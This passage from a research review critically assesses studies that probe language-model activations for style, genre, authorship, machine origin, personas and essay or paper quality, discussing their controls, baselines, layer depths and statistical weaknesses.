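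They averaged the activations over each chunk and trained a range of standard classifiers at every layer. The best macro F1, an average that gives each category equal weight, was 0.98 on the generated texts and 0.71 on CORE. Scores on both sets of texts rose with layer depth.

The two datasets differ in the number of categories and in how easily those categories can be separated. Code contains brackets and semicolons, and instructions often come as numbered steps, so counting characters might classify the generated texts nearly as well. News reports and opinion pieces on the web are harder to separate. The lower score is therefore more informative, but it is hard to judge because Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did not train a classifier on the words alone for comparison.

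Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues use a copy of Mistral with random weights as what they call a control task, rather than a task with random labels. The trained model's activations gave better scores than the random model's, so training made genre easier to read from the activations. Training also makes topic and layout easier to read, so this result can't rule out spurious correlations, although they say it does. They also describe only a random division of chunks into training and test sets. Chunks of one generated text could end up in both sets, and a classifier could use the subject of a story to recognise its other parts. Their two-dimensional plots don't help to settle the matter, because the vectors in them come from a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

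Hicke and Mimno studied literary genre using 30 novels classed as fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery or science fiction. Each novel has a different author, so recognising a writer couldn't help with the held-out novels. Their two best models still scored about 2.5 times chance on these. Punctuation and capital letters, which had mattered slightly for authorship, made almost no difference. This is plausible because each genre includes five or six authors with different habits. But the task can't separate style from subject, because subject matter such as spaceships and duels is part of what defines these genres.

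### Literary prose

The highest count of style neurons comes from *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025). Enkhbayar ran Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and imitations written by GPT-4 through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and averaged the activation of each MLP neuron over chunks of 512 tokens. In layers 16 to 23, 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons differed between the two sets of chunks at p < 0.05.

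Of the neurons tested, 83% passed. If the two sets of text had not differed, about 5%, or 1,638, would have passed by chance. The excess shows that the texts differ, which was already known. One is a story from 1853 and the other is recent machine output, so they differ in vocabulary, spelling, punctuation, events and probably formatting. A neuron that responds even slightly to any of these differences can pass the test.

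The test was also very sensitive. With the reported 156 and 153 chunks, a neuron passes if its means differ by only about 0.22 standard deviations. The calculation treats the chunks as independent, but neighbouring chunks share 128 tokens and all the originals come from a single story. The experiment therefore has only one example of literary prose to compare with imitation. A stricter threshold would shorten the list of neurons without showing which difference between the texts they respond to. To show that, Enkhbayar would need several authors and imitators, with some held out.

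The reported numbers also conflict. The text gives the largest difference as 1.4 standard deviations, while the tables give 3.12. The method section specifies a threshold of about 0.00000001 to correct for multiple tests, but the headline count uses 0.05. To get 156 chunks with the stated overlap, the story would have to be about 60,000 tokens long, far more than its 14,000 words would produce. Enkhbayar states that layers 0 to 15 show little difference but presents measurements only for later layers, so the results don't establish that style is located in the late layers.

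Unlike the probing studies in this section, this one also intervened. Enkhbayar set neurons to zero while GPT-2 continued three prompts, and scored the output with a formula based on short words, sentence length and commas. Removing neurons from layer 21 gave these results:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
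| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better (from 0.793 to 0.997) |

Removing neurons from several layers at once lowered the score in every combination Enkhbayar tried. He suggests that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it. The general caution is sound, but the scoring formula is too crude to support the claim that the prose improved, because a damaged model that strings short words together with commas could score well.

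There are two more reasons for doubt. Amplifying the neurons that responded more strongly to Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas, so this measure could count either amplifying or removing them as an improvement. Also, before any neurons were removed, GPT-2 continued the story's opening with text close to Melville's next sentence, probably from memory. A formula that leaves much room for improvement over that text is a poor measure of Melville's style. The obvious next steps would be to remove random neurons and to ask readers to judge the results.

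### Machine origin and personas

The evidence that a probe can recognise machine-generated text is stronger. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced each layer's last-token activations from Llama-3-8B to 100 principal components and trained logistic regressions on them. They used four benchmarks that vary the text's subject area, language, generating model and task. The probes improved on 16 existing detectors by about 11 AUC points on texts from a new setting, and came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training examples.

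Quaremba and colleagues also found that probes trained in different settings learned similar directions. More flexible probes did worse than linear ones in both familiar and new settings. A probe's score rose with how much an AI system had edited a human text. A cue found in only one collection of texts is unlikely to explain all of these results.

It is less clear that the property is style. Several existing detectors rely only on how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-generated text tends to be more predictable. One of them, Binoculars, reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on the benchmark of different subject areas. Llama computes its own predictions for every text it processes, so the probes may partly detect how well those predictions fit the text. This signal would be useful for detection, but it would not correspond to a writing habit such as hedging.

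The evidence about which layers distinguish human from machine text is weaker than the evidence that the two can be told apart. It comes from plots of Wikipedia texts on the first two principal components, where the human and machine texts overlap in the first layer and form separate groups from layer 6 onward. A probe might find the difference earlier, in a component with less variance. The detectors combine all 32 layers, so their accuracy can't be attributed to any one layer.

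For *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma-3-4b-it write introductions to research articles in the role of a British or Chinese academic. They combined 45 templates with six personas to get 270 texts. They then averaged the activations over the generated tokens and trained a logistic regression at each of 35 layers. Cross-validated accuracy peaked at 0.968 at layer 18, and the probe from that layer classified all 54 held-out texts correctly.

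Jackson and colleagues used more extensive controls than most of these studies did. With shuffled labels, mean accuracy was 0.499. A classifier that used words and word pairs from the generated text scored 0.371. When they trained the probe on one family of templates and tested it on another, accuracy was above 0.844 in five of six cases and 0.589 in the sixth.

None of these controls addresses the most likely shortcut, picking up the nationality stated in the prompt. Jackson and colleagues excluded the prompt's tokens from the average, but attention can copy "British" or "Chinese" from the prompt into the representation of every later token. The probe may therefore detect the instruction rather than a feature of the writing. Two other attributes named in the prompt, the language of instruction and the academic's role, were also easiest to read at layer 18.

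The generated texts support this suspicion. Across whole texts, Jackson and colleagues found no significant difference between the nationalities in hedging, passive voice or any other feature they measured. They interpret this as cultural patterns that exist inside the model but don't appear in its output. They found more hedging in the British texts at tokens the probe had scored highly (3.4% against 2.3%), but tokens chosen this way aren't a fair sample of the writing. A simple test would be to remove the prompt, run the finished texts through the model again and train a new probe. If accuracy fell to chance, the original probe was detecting the instruction in the prompt.

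The word-based classifier scored 0.371, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts, which may be nearly identical. If a British test text's closest match in the training set is Chinese, the classifier will tend to choose the wrong label. Holding out whole templates would avoid this and give a fairer baseline.

### Why the reported depths disagree

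The studies place style almost everywhere in the network:

| Study and property | Model and number of layers | Vector | Reported depth | Main weakness as evidence of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, formality and complexity | BERT and RoBERTa models, 12 or 24 | Each word, scores averaged | Layers 1 to 12 | Best model differs between properties |
| Sarfati and colleagues, authorship | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 | Last token | Rises with depth | Same novels in training and test |
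| Alshomary and colleagues, authorship | Small RoBERTa trained on the task, 6 | Summary of several excerpts | Early for new sources, late for familiar ones | Authors may differ in topic |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, genre | Mistral-7B, 32 | Mean over tokens | Rises with depth | No text-only baseline |
| Enkhbayar, literary prose | GPT-2 Medium, 24 | Mean over tokens, single neurons | Layers 16 to 23 | No data shown for other layers |
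| Quaremba and colleagues, machine origin | Llama-3-8B, 32 | Last token | Visible from layer 6 | Depth judged from a plot |
| Jackson and colleagues, assigned nationality | Gemma-3-4b-it, 35 | Mean over generated tokens | Peak at layer 18 | Prompt states the nationality |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the reported depths are defined differently and one property could fit all of them. Layer 6 is where a difference first becomes visible, layer 18 is where a score is highest, and layers 16 to 23 are a range that Enkhbayar chose in advance.

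The choice of token probably explains why the layers were early in Lyu and colleagues' study and deep in Sarfati and colleagues'. Word vectors carry information about formality from the start, whereas information about the author has to reach the last token of a chunk from other tokens. But the choice of token can't explain every result, because Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged over all tokens and still found that scores rose with depth, while Quaremba and colleagues used the last token and saw a separation less than a fifth of the way through the model.

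Differences between models seem to matter less for authorship, at least among left-to-right models, since Sarfati and colleagues found the same rise in all five they tested. Differences between properties are harder to assess. Lyu and colleagues measured several properties with one method, but the best layers changed with text length and how words were combined, as well as with the property. Jackson and colleagues also used one method for three attributes, and all three peaked at layer 18, but the prompt had named all of them.

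Alshomary and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about controls. They kept the model, the property and the method the same, and the most useful layers moved from late to early when the test texts came from a new source. It is uncertain whether frozen models behave the same way, because Alshomary and colleagues had trained every layer to recognise authors, and a frozen model's layers have not had this training. If frozen models do behave the same way, the late peaks in studies that train and test on the same sources may partly reflect those sources.

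The novels used by Sarfati and colleagues could help distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could probe the same chunks using the last token and using the mean across tokens, first on the novels used in training and then on other novels by the same writers. If the mean worked at layer 0 on the new novels, word choice would be enough to identify the writers, and the late rise at the last token would mostly show the layer at which that information reaches it.

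## What is known about text quality

Quality labels are judgements, and researchers have taken them from very different sources. For essays they mostly use raters' marks, and for scientific papers they have used citation counts. Cegin and colleagues used machine-translated text as their examples of poor writing, so their probe may largely detect traces of translation. Essay marks come closest to what a reader would call writing quality, and three recent studies have looked for information about them inside language models.

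### Predicting marks on a new essay prompt

*Activations as Features* used the ASAP and ASAP++ collections of school students' essays, written in response to eight prompts. Raters gave each essay an overall score and scores for several traits, such as content, organisation, sentence fluency and conventions. Chi and colleagues gave a language model the prompt, the essay and a request to evaluate the essay for one trait, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a ridge probe on the essays from seven prompts and tested it on those from the eighth, holding out each prompt in turn.

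The table compares three models with KAES, the best earlier system for scoring essays on new prompts. The first column shows the average over prompts and traits.

| Mean QWK | All traits | Overall score | Sentence fluency | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAES | 0.597 | 0.679 | 0.574 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, best head | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.605 | 0.549 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, best head | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.656 | 0.546 |
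| Qwen3-8B, best head | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.542 |

Chi and colleagues warn that these figures don't show that their method outperforms the earlier systems, because they picked the best head by its score on the test essays. Llama-2 has 1,024 heads, so the highest score is partly luck.

Picking the head this way also uses the human marks for the held-out prompt. A probe may rank the new essays well but score them all too high or too low, which lowers QWK. The winning head may be one whose predictions happen to fit the new prompt's scale. A teacher with a new prompt and no marked essays could not find that head. A fair test would train on six prompts, choose the head on a seventh and score it on the eighth.

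A QWK of 0.65 is too far above the chance level of 0 to be luck, so the marks can be decoded from at least some heads. It is unknown how much these heads outperform KAES, and they may not outperform it at all. The paper nevertheless lists among its contributions that some heads outperform existing methods.

The paper also claims that results improve on every prompt and trait as models get larger. The averages for the four Qwen3 models do rise with size, but on prompt 7 the smallest model did best, scoring 0.570 against 0.521 for the largest.

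The choice of training prompts also affected the scores. When Chi and colleagues left prompt 7 out of the training data, Llama-2's QWK on prompt 8 rose by 23% for conventions and 14% for content, but its QWK for content on prompt 3 fell by 3%. Marks for the same trait therefore don't seem to mean quite the same thing on every prompt, either because raters used the scale differently or because the tasks called for different writing.

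### The effect of asking for an evaluation

Chi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2 with parts of the input removed:

| Input | All traits | Overall score | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prompt, essay and instruction | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.658 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 | 0.653 | 0.436 |
| Essay prompt and essay | 0.541 | 0.583 | 0.441 |
| Essay only | 0.527 | 0.579 | 0.412 |

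When the model was given only the essay, the mean was lower than that of all six earlier systems (0.543 to 0.597), even though Chi and colleagues still chose the head that did best on the test essays. Therefore, 0.652 is a poor estimate of how well quality can be read from the model when nobody has asked it for an evaluation.

Since the instruction comes after the essay, the third row shows what a probe would find at the end of the essay in the full input, apart from small differences in formatting. Between that point and the end of the instruction, the mean rises from 0.541 to 0.652.

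The instruction may lead the model to form a verdict, or the extra tokens may just give it more opportunity to gather information from the essay into one place. A neutral request of the same length, such as one to name the essay's subject, would help separate these explanations. Averaging the activations over the essay's tokens would show how much a probe can read without any request.

In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) studied eight language models using two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. They report that representations of quality "remain robust across prompting strategies". This can be reconciled with the drop in Llama-2 if different ways of asking for a score work equally well, but all work better than not asking.

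### Linear and non-linear probes

Chi and colleagues also trained MLPs on the head outputs, but these did worse than the linear probes. For Qwen3-8B, the mean QWK was 0.554 for the MLPs and 0.654 for the linear probes. Chi and colleagues took the gap as evidence that the model represents essay quality linearly.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an MLP can compute anything a linear probe can. The MLPs had 256 hidden units with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and two such units are enough to reproduce any weighted sum:

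w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x)

A lower score on new essays therefore means that training found a worse solution, or one that overfits the training prompts. It doesn't show that the activations lack non-linear information.

The scores for separate traits suggest that training was the problem. Qwen3-8B's MLP almost matched its linear probe on the overall score, which is available for every prompt (0.689 against 0.709). On organisation, which raters scored for only four prompts, the MLP reached 0.296 and the linear probe 0.590. Chi and colleagues trained the MLPs in batches of 2,048 essays. With a few thousand essays, each pass through the data updates the weights only two or three times, so the networks for organisation may have barely learned the task. Ridge regression doesn't have this problem because it has an exact solution.

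Zuo and colleagues' results provide a better argument for linear encoding, because their non-linear probes outperformed their linear ones only slightly and inconsistently. If a well-trained non-linear probe gains almost nothing over a linear one, the linear probe has probably captured most of the relevant information. The result still doesn't show which property the probe detects, since a linear probe may predict essay length just as well.

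### The depth at which marks are readable

Chi and colleagues present heatmaps of their scores for individual heads. They report that heads in layers 10 to 16 of Llama-2 predicted some traits on some prompts better than heads in layers 1 to 5 or 21 to 25. This pattern, as they describe it, holds for particular combinations of trait and prompt, so it can't support a general claim that quality is located in the middle layers.

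The weaker results in some layers may have other explanations. Chi and colleagues used the same ridge penalty of 0.01 for every head, which constrains the probe more for any heads with smaller outputs. And if heads in layers 21 to 25 stop fetching information about the essay, the residual stream may still contain what earlier heads added. Probing the residual stream at each layer, with standardised activations, would address both points.

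Their t-SNE plots show high-scoring and low-scoring essays in different regions. Each plot seems to cover a single prompt, so topic can't explain this, but essay length could. t-SNE also can't show how well the groups separate.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, probed every layer of 25 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The models had 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. The texts were 75 responses to BESTEP, an English exam for college students in Taiwan. Huang and colleagues gave each model a grading prompt and recorded the residual stream at the last token, where the model would write its score. For each layer and task, they trained a ridge probe on all but one response, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every response.

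| Task | Responses | Mean length | Mean R² at the best layer | Models that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.432 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails | 24 | 117 words | 0.633 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.773 | 25 of 25 |

The last column comes from a permutation test at the best layer, with 1,000 shuffles. Huang and colleagues multiplied each p-value by the model's number of layers (a Bonferroni correction) because they had picked the best layer after seeing the results. For the short answers, the correction reduced the number of models that passed from 24, nearly all of them, to 9.

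The correction may be too strict, though. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The correction raises this to 0.032 for a model with 32 layers. If one shuffle does as well as the real scores, the corrected value is 0.064 and the model fails the test. Huang and colleagues note that repeating the choice of layer in each shuffle would avoid this problem.

Passing in all 25 models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models all processed the same 30 essays. If an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with the scores in those essays, every model's probe can use it. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. For an R² of 0.773, treated as a squared correlation, the 95% interval with 30 essays is about 0.58 to 0.89, and this doesn't account for the choice of layer.

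In most models, probes predicted the marks less well in the last layers. Across the 75 combinations of model and task, R² fell by a median of 34% from the best layer to the last. In 14 combinations, the probe on the last layer did worse than always predicting the average mark. Some fall is inevitable because the best layer is the one with the highest of many noisy R² values. Huang and colleagues centred the activations but don't report standardising them, so a few very large coordinates could have harmed the probes in the late layers. The fall agrees with the general finding that many properties are hard to read from final layers, but its size depends on the comparison with the best layer and on how the activations were scaled.

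It is unclear whether the length of a text affects how deep in the model its quality is represented. Zuo and colleagues identified "essay scoring neurons", whose activations correlate strongly with essay marks, and found that these neurons lie in deeper layers for longer essays. The location of neurons that correlate with marks isn't evidence that the model relies on those layers, although Zuo and colleagues describe longer essays as "relying more heavily on deeper layers". They also found that the neurons' behaviour was sensitive to targeted intervention, which is better evidence of some causal role.

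The shift could come from differences other than length. Long and short essays often answer different prompts, and raters may have marked them on different scales. The cause could also be purely statistical. Suppose some neurons in the early layers mainly respond to length. These neurons would correlate with the marks among short essays, where an extra paragraph may raise the mark considerably. Among long essays, where another paragraph matters less, they would drop off the list, and the remaining neurons would be deeper on average.

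Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. The short answers had the deepest or second-deepest peak of the three tasks in 23 of the 25 models. But a random order would put them there in about 17 models, and most of the peaks for short answers failed the corrected test, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The two studies also measured different things, one the location of neurons and the other the best layer for a probe. Cutting the same essays to several lengths and repeating both analyses would be more informative than comparing different tasks.

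### Separate criteria or one overall judgement

A teacher may mark grammar, vocabulary and argument separately, and a model might also represent them separately. Chi and colleagues computed a direction in one head's activations for each trait and prompt, using the differences between higher- and lower-scoring essays. On five of the eight prompts, the average cosine similarity between the directions for different traits was usually above 0.8. The directions for language and narrativity were fairly consistent across prompts, while those for content varied more.

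Chi and colleagues conclude that models adapt their "evaluation perspectives" to the trait and the type of essay. However, a direction found this way reflects every difference between high- and low-scoring essays, including length and vocabulary. These differences can vary between prompts even if the model evaluates essays the same way. Directions from small groups of essays also differ by chance.

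As a second argument for different perspectives, they applied the probes from eight heads to every word of an essay and found that the probes gave the same words different scores. But they had trained the probes only on the last token of the input, so the probes may be unreliable on other tokens.

Huang and colleagues isolated the criteria more carefully. They took 26 high-scoring responses and had Llama 3.3 write a damaged version of each for every criterion its task used, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. They told the model to keep the meaning and the other criteria unchanged and the length within 10%. Two trained graders, working separately, correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 damaged texts. Huang and colleagues then computed the direction for each criterion by subtracting the mean activation of the damaged versions from that of the originals, using only 5, 9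 or 12 pairs of texts depending on the task.

For emails and essays, the direction for a criterion was usually more similar to the directions for the same criterion in other tasks than to those for other criteria in the same task. The directions for relevance of argument and grammar had a similarity of −0.10 after correction for noise, so they were clearly separate. For short answers, grammar and spelling had a corrected similarity of 1.00. This may be because some of the versions with damaged spelling had also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which could affect a direction for grammar.

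Huang and colleagues then tested whether the models used these directions. They steered each model with them, one direction and one layer at a time, while it graded a damaged text, and measured the change in its expected score:

expected score = Σ k · P(k)

Here k runs over the digits of the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the model writes k. They reasoned that if the model controls its criteria independently, the grammar direction should help a text with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

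The directions for five of the six criteria raised the score, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points, while the direction for the sixth, relevance of argument, had no detectable effect. The matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the average size of the effect. Among the quarter of directions that Huang and colleagues could measure most reliably, the advantage was larger but still modest, at 8.3%. They conclude that the models have one shared control for the score, which the different directions affect with different strengths.

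This comparison can't establish that conclusion, because it measures only the overall score. Suppose a model scores grammar and vocabulary independently and averages the two. A text with 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary gets 3.5, and adding one point to either raises the average to 4. The direction that matches the text's weakest criterion therefore has no advantage, even though the model keeps the criteria separate. It would have an advantage only if improving the weakest criterion raised the overall score more than improving another. A more direct test would ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and check whether each direction mainly changes its own score.

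A further experiment gives better evidence for a shared control. Huang and colleagues removed the component that all the directions for a task have in common. What remained of the matching directions no longer raised the score. It changed the score by −0.093 points on average, close to the −0.101 for random directions, so most of the effect came from the shared component. That component may reflect a general impression of quality, but it may also reflect Llama's rewriting, because Llama had rewritten all of the damaged texts and none of the originals. Having Llama rewrite the originals without damaging them would help separate these explanations.

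Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for a shared control. The models may merge criteria that the exam keeps apart, or they may reproduce the halo effect, in which a human rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. If human marks for grammar and vocabulary rise and fall together, a model that treats them as one judgement is imitating human raters accurately. The 75 responses have only overall marks, so Huang and colleagues could not compare the models with human marks for each criterion.

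The models' own scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human marks. But the advantage of the matching direction was still just 1.9% in the seven models with a correlation of at least 0.6, so weak grading doesn't obviously explain why the advantage is small.

Adding the direction that best predicted the human marks raised the score by 0.13 points on average, and at every strength it raised the score less than the criterion directions did. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' scores may depend more on surface features than on the information that predicts the human marks.

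### Essay length as a rival explanation

Longer essays tend to get higher marks, and a probe can probably estimate length from the activations. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, show how much length could explain. They had 18 open-weight language models score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.604.

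Rangel and Davalos compared this with a rule that predicts an essay's mark from its word count alone. They learned five cut-points from 100 human-marked essays. These are the lengths at which the predicted mark goes up by one. On the remaining essays, the rule reached a QWK of 0.688, compared with about 0.745 between two human raters on this dataset. When they learned the cut-points on six essay prompts and applied them to a seventh, the average QWK was still about 0.67, though it fell to 0.49 on one prompt.

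The length rule had an advantage because it could learn the raters' scale from marked essays, while the models received only the scoring guide. With cut-points learned from the same 100 essays, the average score of the three best models reached 0.621, still below the length rule. Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary models, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.748. But that figure comes from only 50 essays, and its interval, 0.588 to 0.853, is too wide to show whether the model beats the length rule.

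The raters' marks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, while the median correlation for the models' own scores was 0.42. Researchers train probes on the raters' marks, so a probe can learn to weight length as heavily as the raters do, even if the model doesn't. The probe may then predict the marks better than the model's own answers do without detecting a more accurate judgement of quality inside the model.

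Neither Chi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report a length baseline, so it is unknown how much of their results length could explain. The 0.67 isn't directly comparable with the QWK of 0.709 that Chi and colleagues obtained for overall scores, because ASAP 2.0, the dataset Rangel and Davalos used, has different prompts and a single scale. It does show that a respectable score on new prompts is possible without understanding the essays. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also found that surface features, including length, did nearly as well as proficiency probes on unseen corpora.

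Length probably doesn't explain everything. After Rangel and Davalos controlled for it, the models' scores still had a median correlation of 0.36 with the human marks. Combining length with the average score of the three best models raised QWK to 0.758, well above either alone. The models' outputs therefore contain information about quality that length does not, and their activations must contain it too. To measure it, a researcher could compare two predictions of the marks on held-out essays:

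added value = R²(length and activations) − R²(length)

Calculating this at every layer would show how much information about quality the activations add beyond length. The resulting layer profile could differ from the original if length and other signs of quality are easiest to read in different layers.

Length can reflect quality as well as introduce error. An essay that develops its argument and discusses evidence needs more space than one that stops after two assertions, so raters may be rewarding development rather than length itself. Controlling for length also removes some of the differences in development. Using only essays of similar length would avoid relying on a statistical correction, but it would exclude many of the weakest and strongest essays.

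Research on translation shows that it is easy to check whether length explains a probe's results. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) trained probes on a small frozen model to predict human ratings of translations from English into six Indian languages. At the best of six layers, the mean rank correlation with the ratings was 0.527. Predictions from the lengths of the source and the translation reached 0.218 and did worse than the probe in every language, so length is a poor explanation for the result. The choice of layer mattered little, since the layers at the two ends of the tested range scored 0.501 and 0.496.

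### Citations as a measure of scientific quality

McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, studied how language models encode the quality of computer-science papers. They started from 38,639 papers and compared the top and bottom quarters on three measures of quality: citations and two journal ratings. A Gemma 2 model wrote a three-sentence summary of each paper, and the researchers analysed the activations for the summary's tokens.

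They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σ f(k) d(k)

Most of the values f(k) are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each direction d(k) corresponds to a single concept, which they can name by reading the texts where f(k) is high. McCoubrey and colleagues averaged these values over each summary and trained decision trees to predict which quarter the paper belonged to, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

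| Accuracy | Decision trees, mean of three versions | BERT trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Journal's SJR rating | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| Journal's h-index | 73.1% | 82.7% |

The named features help show what the trees detected. For citations, they included ones for survey articles and for popular technologies such as big data and cloud computing. Surveys and fashionable topics attract citations whether or not the research is good, so the study is better evidence about impact than about quality. One feature seemed to respond to text length, even though McCoubrey and colleagues had fixed the number of sentences in the summaries to avoid that.

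The journal ratings have a further weakness. All papers in a journal share its current rating, and McCoubrey and colleagues describe dividing the papers 70:30 into training and test data. Unless all of a journal's papers are in the same set, a tree can use the journal's subject to predict its rating.

The study also provides little evidence about depth. It compared only two layers of the larger model, with mean accuracy of 73.4% at layer 20 and 71.0% at layer 31. McCoubrey and colleagues see a modest benefit in middle-layer activations, but they had chosen the size of the trees using layer 20, which favours that layer. Layer 31 did better for the journal's h-index.
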